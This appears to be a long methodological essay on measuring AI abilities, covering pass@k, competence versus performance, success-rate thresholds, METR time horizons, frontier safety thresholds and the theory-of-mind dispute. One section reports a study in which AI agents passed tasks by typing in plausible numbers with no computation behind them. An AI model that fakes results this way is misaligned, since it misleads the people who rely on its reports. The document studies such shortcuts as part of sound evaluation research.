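| "It can do this with retries and a checker" | High pass@k and a checker that catches wrong results | True of nearly every item | True of six items in ten, which don't need retries |
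| "It will probably do the next one" | Success rate on a fair sample of similar items | 60% chance | 60% chance if the item is new |
| "It has mastered this kind of task" | High pass^k on varied items of that kind | False | True only if the six items form a recognisable kind |

One success is sometimes enough. A mathematical proof has to be found only once, and earlier failed attempts don't make it less valid. But one correct answer to a four-option question is very little evidence of ability, because a random guess would be right a quarter of the time.

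*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, treats pass@3 as a sign of capability and pass^3 as a sign of reliability, and finds that pass@3 scores are two to three times as high as pass^3 scores. But pass@k approaches 100% as k grows for any item the system has some chance of solving. A system that guesses at random among four options has a pass@20 of 99.7%. A high pass@k is therefore evidence of a useful ability only if chance alone would rarely produce a success. Users benefit only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

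Failed attempts can be difficult to recognize. Li and colleagues looked at nearly 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models and found that in 81% of them, the model had made changes in the software and then ended the conversation normally. A checker that looked only for these signs would accept 81% of wrong results, even if it also accepted every correct one. If the erratic system, which succeeds with probability 0.6 on each attempt, retried until this checker accepted, the accepted result would be correct with a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.81), or 65%. With a perfect checker, retries would bring its success rate close to 100%. Failed attempts at business tasks can also do damage. The benchmark restores the database before each attempt, but a company can't always take back a refund.

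Predictions about the next item depend on whether the system has attempted it before. After one success on an item, the erratic system still has a 60% chance of passing it again. The guessing system has an 83% chance, because its first success was probably not a guess, and the consistent system is certain to pass. For an item the system has not attempted, the prediction has to rely on the overall success rate, which applies only if the item resembles those in the test.

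A claim of mastery needs the most evidence. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts at one item don't rule out a success rate well below 100%, since a system with an 86% chance of success on each attempt would get the same result about 5% of the time. Repeating one item also doesn't show that the system can do others of the same kind, so evaluators need many varied items. They also have to decide what success rate counts as mastery.

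### Competence and performance

A precise success rate can still misrepresent an ability. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence (what a speaker knows) from performance (what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the right form, so the mistake is one of performance. An English speaker who can't understand Mandarin lacks competence in Mandarin.

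Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence without referring to knowledge, so that the terms can apply to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a competent student who panics performs badly.

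Successes without competence are a practical problem in AI evaluation. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) checked 84 passes by AI agents on long professional tasks. They reran the grading, traced where each answer came from, compared the agent's final report with what had happened, and repeated the task five times. Only 19 passes cleared all four checks. All five agents had some passes where the answer had no traceable computation behind it, such as when the agent had typed in a plausible number.

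The other 65 passes may not all have been shortcuts, because a pass also fails the checks if its result changes between runs or if the researchers can't rerun the grading. On a second benchmark, where 42% of 180 passes cleared all four checks, unstable results were the main problem. The checks can also miss a shortcut, because a made-up number looks computed if the agent writes a program that prints it.

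### The case for applying the distinction to AI

Millière and Rathkopf argue that AI researchers are quick to suspect that a success might not show competence, but tend to accept a failure as showing a lack of it. They describe three kinds of interference that can cause a competent language model to fail.

A test may demand something besides the ability it is meant to measure. One way to test grammar is to show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better. Another is to check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Models often do better on the second test, which doesn't require them to answer a question about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case with a test of false beliefs. A model without further training may be unable to answer in the required format, yet show the ability in the probabilities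 it assigns to different continuations.

A model may also fail because it has too little computation available. One experimental model can go over a problem a variable number of times before answering. In one test question, someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars "had to get larger jars" because something was too big, and the model had to say whether it was the jars or the glow sticks. It favoured the jars after a few passes but correctly favoured the glow sticks after more. Many current systems reason at length before they answer, but a tight limit on that reasoning can still cause failures.

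Finally, one process inside a model can disrupt another. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A network could learn a general method and still make mistakes on new sums, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered until further training removed them.

Firestone's argument comes from psychology, where researchers have to consider such limits when they compare infants or animals with adults, and it asks for the same care with machines. For example, babies' poor control of their hands hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, but they look longer at objects that seem to float than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall.

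### Can the distinction excuse any failure?

The main objection is that a defender of a system can always blame a failure on some hidden limit. If no result could count as evidence that a system lacks an ability, claiming that the system has the ability would not help anyone predict what it will do.

The objection is right about unspecified excuses, but Firestone describes cases in which researchers removed a suspected limit and the failure remained. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Similarly, nine image-recognition networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same.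 Blurred vision couldn't explain this, and neither could a restricted choice of labels, since people had the same two options, so the failure was good evidence that those networks lacked the ability.

An appeal to interference should therefore pass a test:

1. Name the factor, and explain why the ability doesn't include it.
2. Change that factor and nothing else. Success should rise.
3. Check that the change doesn't do the work for the system, as a hint or a worked solution would.
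4. If success doesn't rise, count the failure as evidence against the ability.

The first two steps follow Millière and Rathkopf, who require that the factor lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability. People often disagree about the second requirement. Some language models that solved puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" did much worse when researchers rearranged the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did badly. Letting a model use a program that counts would test the defenders' explanation, but only if both sides agree that counting is not part of the analogy.

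The same failure can count against one ability and not another. In one of the business tasks, an employee who could only read records in an application asked for permission to edit them. The model found the employee eligible and tried to grant the permission, but the software refused because the employee already had access to the application. The model didn't recover from the error. This failure counts against the ability to complete office work, which includes dealing with such errors, but not against the ability to understand the company's policy. Li and colleagues put 97% of GPT-6 Astra's failures in the category for tool errors and unsuccessful searches from which a model didn't recover, though they use this category whenever it applies, even if something else also went wrong.

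Researchers also have to hold people and models to the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether researchers may dismiss human mistakes as slips while counting every mistake by a model as a lack of competence. In one comparison, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

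## Where to set the threshold for having an ability

Anyone who says that a system "can do" a kind of task has to decide what success rate is high enough. Psychometricians call this rate the response probability criterion. AI researchers mostly use 50%, which works well for measurement but is an odd standard of mastery, since we wouldn't normally say that a pharmacist who misreads half of all prescriptions can read them.

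### Why 50% is customary

The Rasch model defines an item's difficulty as the ability level that gives a 50% chance of success. At that level, the item's characteristic curve is steepest and an answer gives the most information about ability. The information is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success, and it falls from 0.25 at 50% to 0.16 at 80% and about 0.01 at 99%. To measure a system's ability with the same precision, an evaluator would need about 25 times as many items that it passes 99% of the time as items that it passes 50% of the time.

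The National Research Council, which advises the US government, gives a real example in *Measuring Literacy* (2005). On a literacy scale from 0 to 500, analysts estimated the score at which an adult has a given chance of writing an adequate letter about a billing error. The margin of uncertainty was 3 points wide for a 50% chance, 4 for 67% and 5 for 80%. It becomes very large at 90% or above, which in the report's view is why testing organisations never use criteria that high.

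These are good reasons to use 50% as a reference point. Pharmacologists quote a drug's half-life for similar reasons, without meaning that the drug stops working then.

If we know the whole curve, we can convert from one criterion to another. Solving the Rasch formula for difficulty, the hardest item that a system passes with probability p or better has

b = θ − ln(p / (1 − p)).

Here are the results for the system with an ability of 1 and the five items with difficulties from −2 to 2:

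| Criterion | Hardest difficulty mastered | Items mastered |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | Four of five |
| 67% (two in three) | 0.31 | Three of five |
| 80% | −0.39 | Two of five |
| 99% | −3.60 | None |

The system is the same in every row. Only the meaning of "mastered" changes.

When items differ in discrimination, the required success rate can change which of two items is harder. The ability needed for a success rate of p is b + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a, where b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Suppose one item has b = 0.5 and a = 2, and another has b = 0 and a = 0.5. A 50% chance of success requires an ability of 0.5 on the first item and 0 on the second. An 80% chance requires 1.19 on the first and 2.77 on the second.

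### The criterion in adult literacy surveys

Educational testers argued publicly about this choice. In 1992 the US Department of Education surveyed the literacy of 26,000 adults with everyday tasks, such as finding a fact in a news article. The test designers divided the scale into five levels. To decide where each level began, they placed each item at the score where an adult had an 80% chance of getting it right.

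*Literacy Levels and the 80 Percent Response Probability Convention*, Kolstad's chapter in the survey's technical manual, traces the 80% figure to the national assessment of schoolchildren. That programme had rejected 50% in the early 1980s because it wanted pupils above the threshold to have a high chance of success. By 1992 it had itself moved to 65%, which its technical director called arbitrary. It later adopted 74% for multiple-choice questions, to allow for guessing.

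The letter about the billing error falls at 246 on the scale with a criterion of 50%, at 264 with 67%, and at 280 with 80%. Level 3 began at 276, so the survey reported the letter as a Level 3 task. The National Research Council calculated that about 55% of people in Level 2 would succeed at writing it, though readers could easily conclude from the survey's report that people in Level 2 were unable to.

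Kolstad worked out where the boundaries would have been with other criteria, keeping similar tasks together in each level.

| Criterion | Top score in Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 225 | 20% | 27% | 32% | 18% | 3% |
| 65% | 202 | 13% | 19% | 30% | 26% | 12% |
| 50% | 183 | 9% | 13% | 24% | 30% | 24% |

Everyone's score is the same in every row, but the share of adults in the two lowest levels falls from 47% to 22%. The drop mattered because commentators had described people in those levels as unable to hold a well-paid job, while most of them had said in the survey that they read and wrote English well or very well. The 80% criterion may have caused part of this disagreement.

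Kolstad accepts that mastery requires a success rate well above 50%, but points out that this doesn't justify choosing 80% over 70%, 75% or 85%. A high criterion reduces the number of people wrongly described as able to do a task, but increases the number wrongly described as unable. Someone who wants to report what adults can't do would need a low criterion, such as 20%, which would put only 5% of adults in Level 1.

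So "can" and "can't" need separate thresholds, with a wide gap between them. If "can" means at least 80% and "can't" means at most 20%, the system with an ability of 1 can do two of the five items, and neither word fits the other three.

For the next survey, in 2003, the Department of Education asked the National Research Council for advice, and the council's committee chose 67%. The judges who helped set the levels disliked working with 50%, and the committee considered 80% too strict for a survey that had no consequences for the people who took it, though it acknowledged that health professionals might want 80% because mistakes with medical instructions are serious.

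There is also a mathematical argument for 67%, but it depends on first deciding to count only the information from correct answers. An item's information, P(1 − P), can be split into a part from correct answers, P²(1 − P), which is largest when P is two-thirds, and a part from wrong answers, P(1 − P)², which is largest when P is one-third. Kolstad notes that counting both parts leads back to about 50%.

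### Choosing a cut score

A criterion sets how reliably someone must succeed, but not how difficult the items must be. Testing organisations also need a cut score, the score that separates one level from the next. They usually ask a panel of judges to set it, and a 1986 review listed 38 methods for setting one.

In the modified Angoff method, each judge imagines a test-taker who is only just competent and estimates that person's chance of success on every item. The sum of these estimates is the pass mark. A judge who gave the five items chances of 0.95, 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27 would set the pass mark at 3.33 items, which corresponds to an ability of 1. The method doesn't require a response probability criterion, but critics say few people can make such estimates well.

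The bookmark method asks for simpler judgements, and the National Research Council used it for the literacy survey:

1. The organisers arrange the items in a booklet from easiest to hardest, according to the ability needed for a 67% chance of success.
2. Each judge reads a description of a level, such as "basic literacy", and goes through the booklet. The judge places a bookmark at the first item on which someone with those skills would have less than a 67% chance.
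3. The judges at each table discuss their choices and place their bookmarks again. They don't have to agree.
4. They learn what share of the population would fall into each level, and then make a final choice. The organisers convert the bookmarks into scores and take the median.

The committee also tested whether judges could adjust to different criteria. It divided 42 judges among nine tables and told three tables to use 80%, three to use 67% and three to use 50%. Judges with a fixed idea of basic literacy should place the bookmark later in the booklet when the criterion is lower, because the same person meets a lower criterion on more items. If they adjusted perfectly, all three groups would set the same cut score.

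The judges didn't adjust their bookmarks enough. For basic literacy in reading prose, the median bookmark was at item 6 with both the 80% and 67% criteria, and at item 8 with 50%. The resulting cut scores were 226 for 80%, 211 for 67% and 205.5 for 50%. In a questionnaire afterwards, 27 of 37 judges correctly described how they would have moved their bookmarks under another criterion, so most understood the principle. But to move a bookmark by the right amount, a judge would have to know how quickly the chance of success falls from one item to the next.

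The committee adds a warning that applies to most AI benchmarks. Designers of licensing exams first study what a job requires, then write items to separate adequate from inadequate candidates. The designers of the literacy survey never tried to find out how much literacy adults need, and according to the National Research Council, no later choice of cut score could make up for that. A benchmark assembled from whatever questions were available has the same limitation. A score of 80% may be impressive, but the test contains no evidence that it is enough for any particular job.

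### Time horizons at 80% and 99%

In METR's time-horizon model, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon. Setting the odds equal to p / (1 − p) and solving for t gives the horizon for any success rate p:

p-horizon = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The table applies this formula to a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, for two values of the slope β.

| Success rate | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1 |
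|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 3 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 7 minutes |

The first column of horizons is close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which imply a slope of about 0.6. The same measurements could therefore give a headline horizon of about 12 hours or about 20 seconds, depending on the threshold. The 20-second figure is much less reliable because it depends almost entirely on the slope.

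The slope is hard to estimate. METR fits the curve by maximising the log-likelihood, which penalises a failure heavily where the predicted success rate is high. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a task at 50%. A few failures on very short tasks therefore flatten the whole curve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better.

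Fitting other reasonable curves reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and increased their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on unseen task families gave every system the same slope. With a common slope, each system's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the ranking of systems and the rate of growth don't depend on which threshold is used. This is a good reason to use 50% for tracking progress, but it doesn't help a user who needs to know which tasks a system will almost always get right.

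"80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean 80% success on a task of typical difficulty for that length, or on a task picked at random from all one-hour tasks. Suppose a system has an 80% chance on a typical task, but half of the tasks are two units harder on the ability scale and half are two units easier. Its chance is then 35% on the harder tasks and 97% on the easier ones, for an average of 66%. At a threshold of 50% the two meanings agree, because the harder tasks lower the average by as much as the easier ones raise it.

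*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on a forum, estimates that the 80% horizons for typical and random tasks differ by about a factor of ten. For one leading model, they were around 110 minutes and 5 minutes, while METR's own figure was 42. The post originally said that METR measures the typical-task horizon, but its author conceded that this was wrong after METR staff commented that their curve is closer to the random-task version, because they fit it to all tasks of each length. A statistician who works with METR also modelled random tasks and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The difference may come from tasks whose human completion times are only expert guesses, since errors in those times look like extra variation in difficulty. An 80% horizon is therefore much less certain than it looks, and a 99% horizon would be even less certain.

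METR says that fitting a 99% horizon would require much larger and better benchmarks, with about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A simple calculation gives a similar number. A system with a true success rate of 99% would pass 300 independent tasks in a row about 5% of the time, so a perfect record on 300 tasks is just enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 99%. A perfect record on 30 tasks would only show that it is above about 90%. METR's suite has around 230 tasks across all lengths.

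The tasks have to be diverse because 300 versions of one problem could all miss the kind of task that makes the system fail. Far fewer than 1% of them can have label errors. If 2% of the tasks are mislabeled, a perfect system scores 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every system is zero. With the 6.49% error rate that Paquin and Jain cite for MMLU, no system could meet even a 95% criterion. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time.

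### Deriving the threshold from the stakes

How high a success rate does a user need? Suppose that a success is worth G, a failure costs L, and the alternative is to leave the task undone. With a success rate of p, handing the task to the system is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when

p > L / (G + L).

The threshold is 50% if a failure does as much harm as a success does good. It is 67% if a failure does twice as much harm, 80% if it does four times as much, and 99% if it does 99 times as much. We can therefore read each of the educational testers' criteria as a view about how harmful mistakes are. The health professionals who might prefer 80% to 67% would be treating a mistake as twice as harmful as the committee did.

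METR says that some tasks, where reliability is critical and results are hard to check, are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. In the formula, a 98% threshold means that a failure does 49 times as much harm as a success does good. METR therefore warns that a system's 50% horizon doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to it.

The alternative to using the system is often a person who would do the task for a net value of V. The system is then better only if p > (V + L) / (G + L). If G and L are both 100, a V of 60 raises the threshold from 50% to 80%.

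Checking lowers the threshold. If a check costs C and catches every failure before it does harm, the user loses only C when the system fails, and the threshold falls to C/G. If the gain G is 100 and the check costs 5, a system is worth using when it succeeds more than 5% of the time. A system with a low success rate can therefore be very useful when a proof checker verifies its output, but nearly useless for medical dosages that nobody will verify.

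L and C both change as systems improve. METR expects that a system needing half as many human interventions would probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention would take longer. A longer horizon may therefore come with a higher threshold.

### Dangerous abilities

For abilities that could help someone do serious harm, the relevant threshold can be far below 50%. An attacker trying to break into a computer network may lose little from a failed attempt, and can tell immediately when one has worked. A system with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, which is its pass@k for k = 50.

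This works only if the attempts are independent. If the 5% means the system can always break into one network in 20 and never into the others, 50 attempts on the same network leave the attacker's chance at 5%. Fifty attempts on different networks would still raise it to 92%. The danger of a low success rate therefore depends partly on whether the attacker needs one particular target or would accept any.

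For a system to have less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, its success rate per attempt must be below about 0.1%. Showing this would take about 3,000 test attempts with no successes. If evaluators make only 50 attempts and all of them fail, the true rate could still be almost 6%, which is more than enough for a patient attacker to succeed. Failure on every attempt in a small test is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks a dangerous ability.

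### How developers word their thresholds

Twelve AI companies have published safety policies that specify what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In 2024, METR noted that every policy it had studied used capability thresholds.

The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its thresholds by consequences instead of success rates. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the "critical capability level" if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A model reaches one of the thresholds for AI research if it can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. For evading oversight, a model reaches a lower "tracked" level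 if Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control.

"Expected harm" suits dangerous abilities better than a fixed success rate because it multiplies the chance of harm by its severity, so a 1% chance of a disaster can exceed the threshold when a 90% chance of a nuisance does not. But the definitions don't give a number for "severe" or for the chance of harm, so two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has reached the level.

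Google also sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. It acknowledges that outsiders may work harder than its own evaluators to bring out a model's abilities, so its tests need to be conservative.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold for cyberattacks is vague. It also objects that the threshold refers to automating attacks, although a model could greatly help human attackers well before it automated anything.

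In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, whereas it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. When the evidence fits neither "can" nor "can't", the company treats the ability as possibly present, without claiming that a model has it. This resembles Kolstad's low criterion for "can't", and it is reasonable when a missed danger does much more harm than an unnecessary precaution. But weak tests also make it impossible to rule anything out, so the announcement alone doesn't show how close a model is to the threshold.

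### Fixed thresholds and thresholds for a purpose

The main argument for a fixed threshold is that it makes results comparable. If METR had used a 50% success rate for one model and 80% for the next, nobody could read a trend from its chart. A fixed threshold also makes it harder for people to change the standard to suit their conclusions. Without one, a company with a disappointing result could decide afterwards that 60% is good enough, and a sceptic could respond to every improvement by asking for a higher rate.

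Results can still be comparable when people use different thresholds for different decisions. Kolstad points out that analysts apply the criterion only when they report results, so they can go back to old surveys and recalculate the levels with a new criterion. Analysts can do the same with AI evaluations if the evaluators publish the fitted curve or the results for each item. The National Research Council similarly recommended that the literacy survey include charts showing that people at every level have some chance of success on each item. Such charts discourage readers from treating a boundary as the point where an ability begins.

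A threshold chosen for a purpose is better for decisions, because the consequences of failure differ so much between tasks. No single threshold could suit both a proof search and a drug dosage. Saying that a system "has the ability" is therefore incomplete without a purpose, just as saying that someone "is tall enough" is incomplete without saying what they are trying to reach. The ability itself doesn't depend on the purpose. The system with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of success on the item at b = −1 whatever it is used for.

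For comparing systems, 50% is a good convention because evaluators can estimate that point most precisely. For deciding whether to use a system, people should work out the success rate they need from the stakes, then measure success near that rate on similar tasks, because extrapolating from 50% to 99% is unreliable. For dangerous abilities, developers should derive the threshold from the possible harm but commit to it before testing, because they have a commercial interest in finding that a model falls below it.

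Developers could set the maximum acceptable success rate per attempt by stating how many attempts an attacker could make and what overall chance of success they would tolerate. For 1,000 attempts and a 5% overall chance, the rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.005%, and confirming that directly would take nearly 60,000 failures in a row. No developer can run that many realistic attacks, so they have to test easier versions of the task, where successes are common enough to count, and set the warning threshold at a difficulty well below that of the attack they are worried about.

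## How one repeated failure weighs against many successes

A system can meet a strict threshold and still fail one easy item every time, like the maze solver that always gets stuck in a maze only 5 squares wide. Some people would dismiss that failure as an outlier, while others would take it as proof that the system never had the ability. To decide who is right, we need to know how often systems with and without the ability would each fail that item.

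### What item response models make of a failure

Under the Rasch model, a system that passes four of the five items with difficulties from −2 to 2 gets the same ability estimate, 1.93, whether it failed the easiest item or the hardest. Yet the model predicts that, among systems of any given ability that pass exactly four items, 64% will have failed the hardest and only 1.2% the easiest.

In the two-parameter model, the ability estimate depends on which item the system failed, but only because items differ in discrimination. If the easiest item has a discrimination of 2 and the others have 1, a system that fails only the easiest item gets an estimate of 0.52, while a system that fails only one of the other items gets 1.90. If the hardest item had the discrimination of 2 instead, failing it would lower the estimate the most.

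Real benchmarks seem to need these weights. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations varied about tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks, and a statistical test rejected equal discriminations on all eight. The Rasch model still did better on seven of them by a stricter criterion that heavily penalises extra parameters. The weights are real, but they are hard to estimate from about 170 test-takers.

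The four-parameter model adds a ceiling, d, to allow for slips:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

If the probability of success has a ceiling of d = 0.98, even the strongest system is expected to fail one easy item in 50, so an easy failure lowers its ability estimate less. Without a ceiling or a guessing floor, a failure on an item with a discrimination of 1 pulls the estimate down with a strength of P, the probability of success, which is close to 1 when the item is far below the system's ability. With the ceiling, the pull of a failure on an item of difficulty b = −2 drops from 0.95 to 0.67 for a system with an ability of 1, and from 0.99 to 0.25 for one with an ability of 3. The drop is larger for the stronger system because its failure is more likely to be a slip.

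On a short test, a ceiling can discount a failure too much. If a system fails only the easiest of the five items, a ceiling of 0.98 leaves it with no finite estimate, as if it had passed everything. If it fails only the hardest, the estimate is 1.96. Analysts therefore need evidence that slips occur at the rate they assume. Rivera and colleagues found that adding a ceiling never gave a better model of their safety benchmarks. This is weak evidence against slips, because the fitting procedure often failed to find the best solution with so many parameters.

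### Repeated failures on the same item

A system with an ability of 1 fails 4.7% of items with difficulty b = −2. If it attempts 20 such items, it has a 62% chance of failing at least one. A single failure on an easy item is therefore normal and is weak evidence about the system.

If a system had an independent 4.7% chance of failing an item on each attempt, the probability of eight failures in a row would be about 1 in 40 billion. So when a system fails the same item all eight times, its chance of success on that item can't really be about 95%. Something about the item, or about items of its kind, must be causing the failures. The cause could be an ambiguous word, a fact the system lacks, a method that doesn't cover this case, or an error in the answer key.

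Rewording the item helps narrow down the cause of a repeated failure. If the system passes the new version, the old wording was probably the problem. If it still fails after several rewordings, the cause is probably the item's content. But rewording won't reveal a wrong answer key, because evaluators usually copy the key to the new version.

Repeated failures on the same item should also count as roughly one item. Suppose a system passes the four harder items and fails the easiest one eight times. If the analyst enters the eight failures as eight separate items instead of one, the Rasch estimate falls from 1.93 to −2.19. The system would then appear far below average because the evaluator tested one item repeatedly.

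There is a standard formula for this. If the results of K attempts at an item correlate at ρ, they are worth about

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. Eight attempts are worth eight if ρ is 0, about 1.2 if it is 0.8, and one if it is 1. In the version of METR's model that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, ρ is 0.1, so eight attempts are worth 4.7.

Ten rewordings of one story may all test the same weakness, so evaluators need items that differ in more than wording to find out whether the weakness extends to a whole class of items.

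### When one failure outweighs twenty successes

Suppose a system passes 20 standard items and then fails an altered version of one of them. It may have the ability the items are meant to test, or it may be using a shortcut that works only on the standard form, and these two explanations predict different results.

| Result | If the system has the ability | If it uses a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a standard item | 95% | 90% |
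| Fails an altered item | 10% | 90% |

If the explanations start out equally likely, each standard success multiplies the odds in favour of ability by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Twenty successes bring the odds to about 3 to 1. The failure on the altered item then multiplies them by 0.10/0.90, or one-ninth, which reverses them to about 3 to 1 in favour of a shortcut. With these numbers, it takes about 41 standard successes to offset one failure on an altered item.

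The same calculation applies to passes and failures. If the system had passed the altered item, the odds in favour of ability would have risen to about 27 to 1. The altered item shifts the odds so much because the two explanations imply different chances of passing it, but almost the same chances of passing standard items.

The conclusion is much weaker if the alteration also makes the item harder. Suppose an able system would fail the altered item 60% of the time. The failure then multiplies the odds by only 0.60/0.90, and they still favor ability by about 2 to 1. Giving a failure a lot of weight therefore requires showing that an able test-taker would rarely fail the same item.

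Failing the same altered item again adds almost no evidence, because a system that failed it once for a stable reason would fail it again whether or not it uses a shortcut. Failing a second, quite different altered item would raise the odds in favour of a shortcut to about 27 to 1.

A third possible explanation is that the system has the ability but lacks some other knowledge that the altered item requires. Such a system would pass 95% of the standard items and fail 90% of the altered ones. Researchers then can't use the failure to distinguish it from a system that uses a shortcut, and the 20 successes slightly favour the missing-knowledge explanation. To tell the two apart, researchers have to test for the missing knowledge separately.

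Ullman (2023) argues in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that outlying failures should outweigh average success rates. He imagines a machine that answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but completely fails 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, yet it may have memorised the small products. Ullman is right that the 100 successes are poor evidence that it can multiply, because a machine that had only memorised the answers would also pass. But 213 × 261 is a much harder problem, and many people who know how to multiply would get it wrong without paper. A product like 2 × 431 would be a better test, since it is easy to work out but unlikely to appear in a memorised table.

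### The dispute over altered theory-of-mind tasks

Ullman was responding to a claim about theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and know. Psychologists often test it in children with false-belief tasks. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside it. A child who understands false beliefs will predict that Sam thinks the bag contains chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. The child should predict that John still thinks the cat is in the basket.

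*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) tested a series of language models on 40 such tasks. In the first version of the study, the best model, a November 2022 form of GPT-3.5, solved 90% of them. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

Ullman then changed the two stories so that the character would no longer hold the false belief, or so that the question was about someone else. He recorded how much probability the same model assigned to the wrong answer.

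| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her what is in the bag | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97% |
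| The question asks where Mark, who moved the cat, thinks it is | 99% |

These are the probabilities of the next word on single items, not failure rates over many items. They also depended on the question. When Ullman added that Sam is delighted to have found the transparent bag and asked what she loves eating, the model gave the right answer, popcorn, a probability of 58%. Adding an extra space to the story made chocolate the more likely answer.

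#### Kosinski's reply

In later versions of the study, Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks. He argued that a few failures don't prove that the model can't solve such tasks or show how often it can, just as seeing a few white swans doesn't prove that all swans are white. He also argued that a failure can have a cause unrelated to the ability being tested. Poor children once failed an intelligence test item because they didn't know what a regatta was, and the language model might have failed because it didn't understand transparency.

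The point about proportions is correct, and eight alterations of two stories provide less evidence than eight independent items would. But Ullman questioned how the model solved tasks, not whether it could solve many of them. Even a few failures can be evidence about how it solved them, if a system with theory of mind would rarely fail in those ways. Kosinski adds that no study can prove that a model lacks theory of mind. That is true, but failures on well-chosen items can still make it much less likely that the model has the ability.

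Kosinski made the test stricter in response to criticism. He revised the items, added three control stories to each task in which the character's belief is true, and reversed all four stories, for example by swapping the popcorn and the chocolate. A model had to answer 16 questions correctly to solve one task. The GPT-3.5 model fell from 90% to 60% with the revised items, and then to 20% with the controls. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, about the level of six-year-old children.

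For the GPT-3.5 model, the larger test mostly confirmed Ullman's suspicion. The all-or-nothing scoring makes the drop look larger, since a model that independently got each question right 90% of the time would solve only 19% of the tasks. But the same rule applied to GPT-4, so the scoring alone can't explain the gap between the two models.

GPT-4 also passed a control much like one of Ullman's alterations. When a cousin told Sam that the bag contained popcorn, GPT-4 answered "popcorn" 99.6% of the time. However, the cousin in Kosinski's story calls after Sam has read the label, while the friend in Ullman's speaks before Sam reads it. Ullman had noticed that GPT-3.5's answers depended strongly on whether the label came last, so Kosinski's version may be easier.

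#### Finding the step that fails

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested Kosinski's suggestion about transparency in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They took 14 stories about transparent containers with misleading labels and added a few words at a time, with each addition stating one step that a reader would normally infer. GPT-4 answered every version 20 times.

| Version of the story | GPT-4's success rate over attempts |
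|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 20% |
| The character reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what it says | 27% |
| She instead visualises what is inside | 56% |
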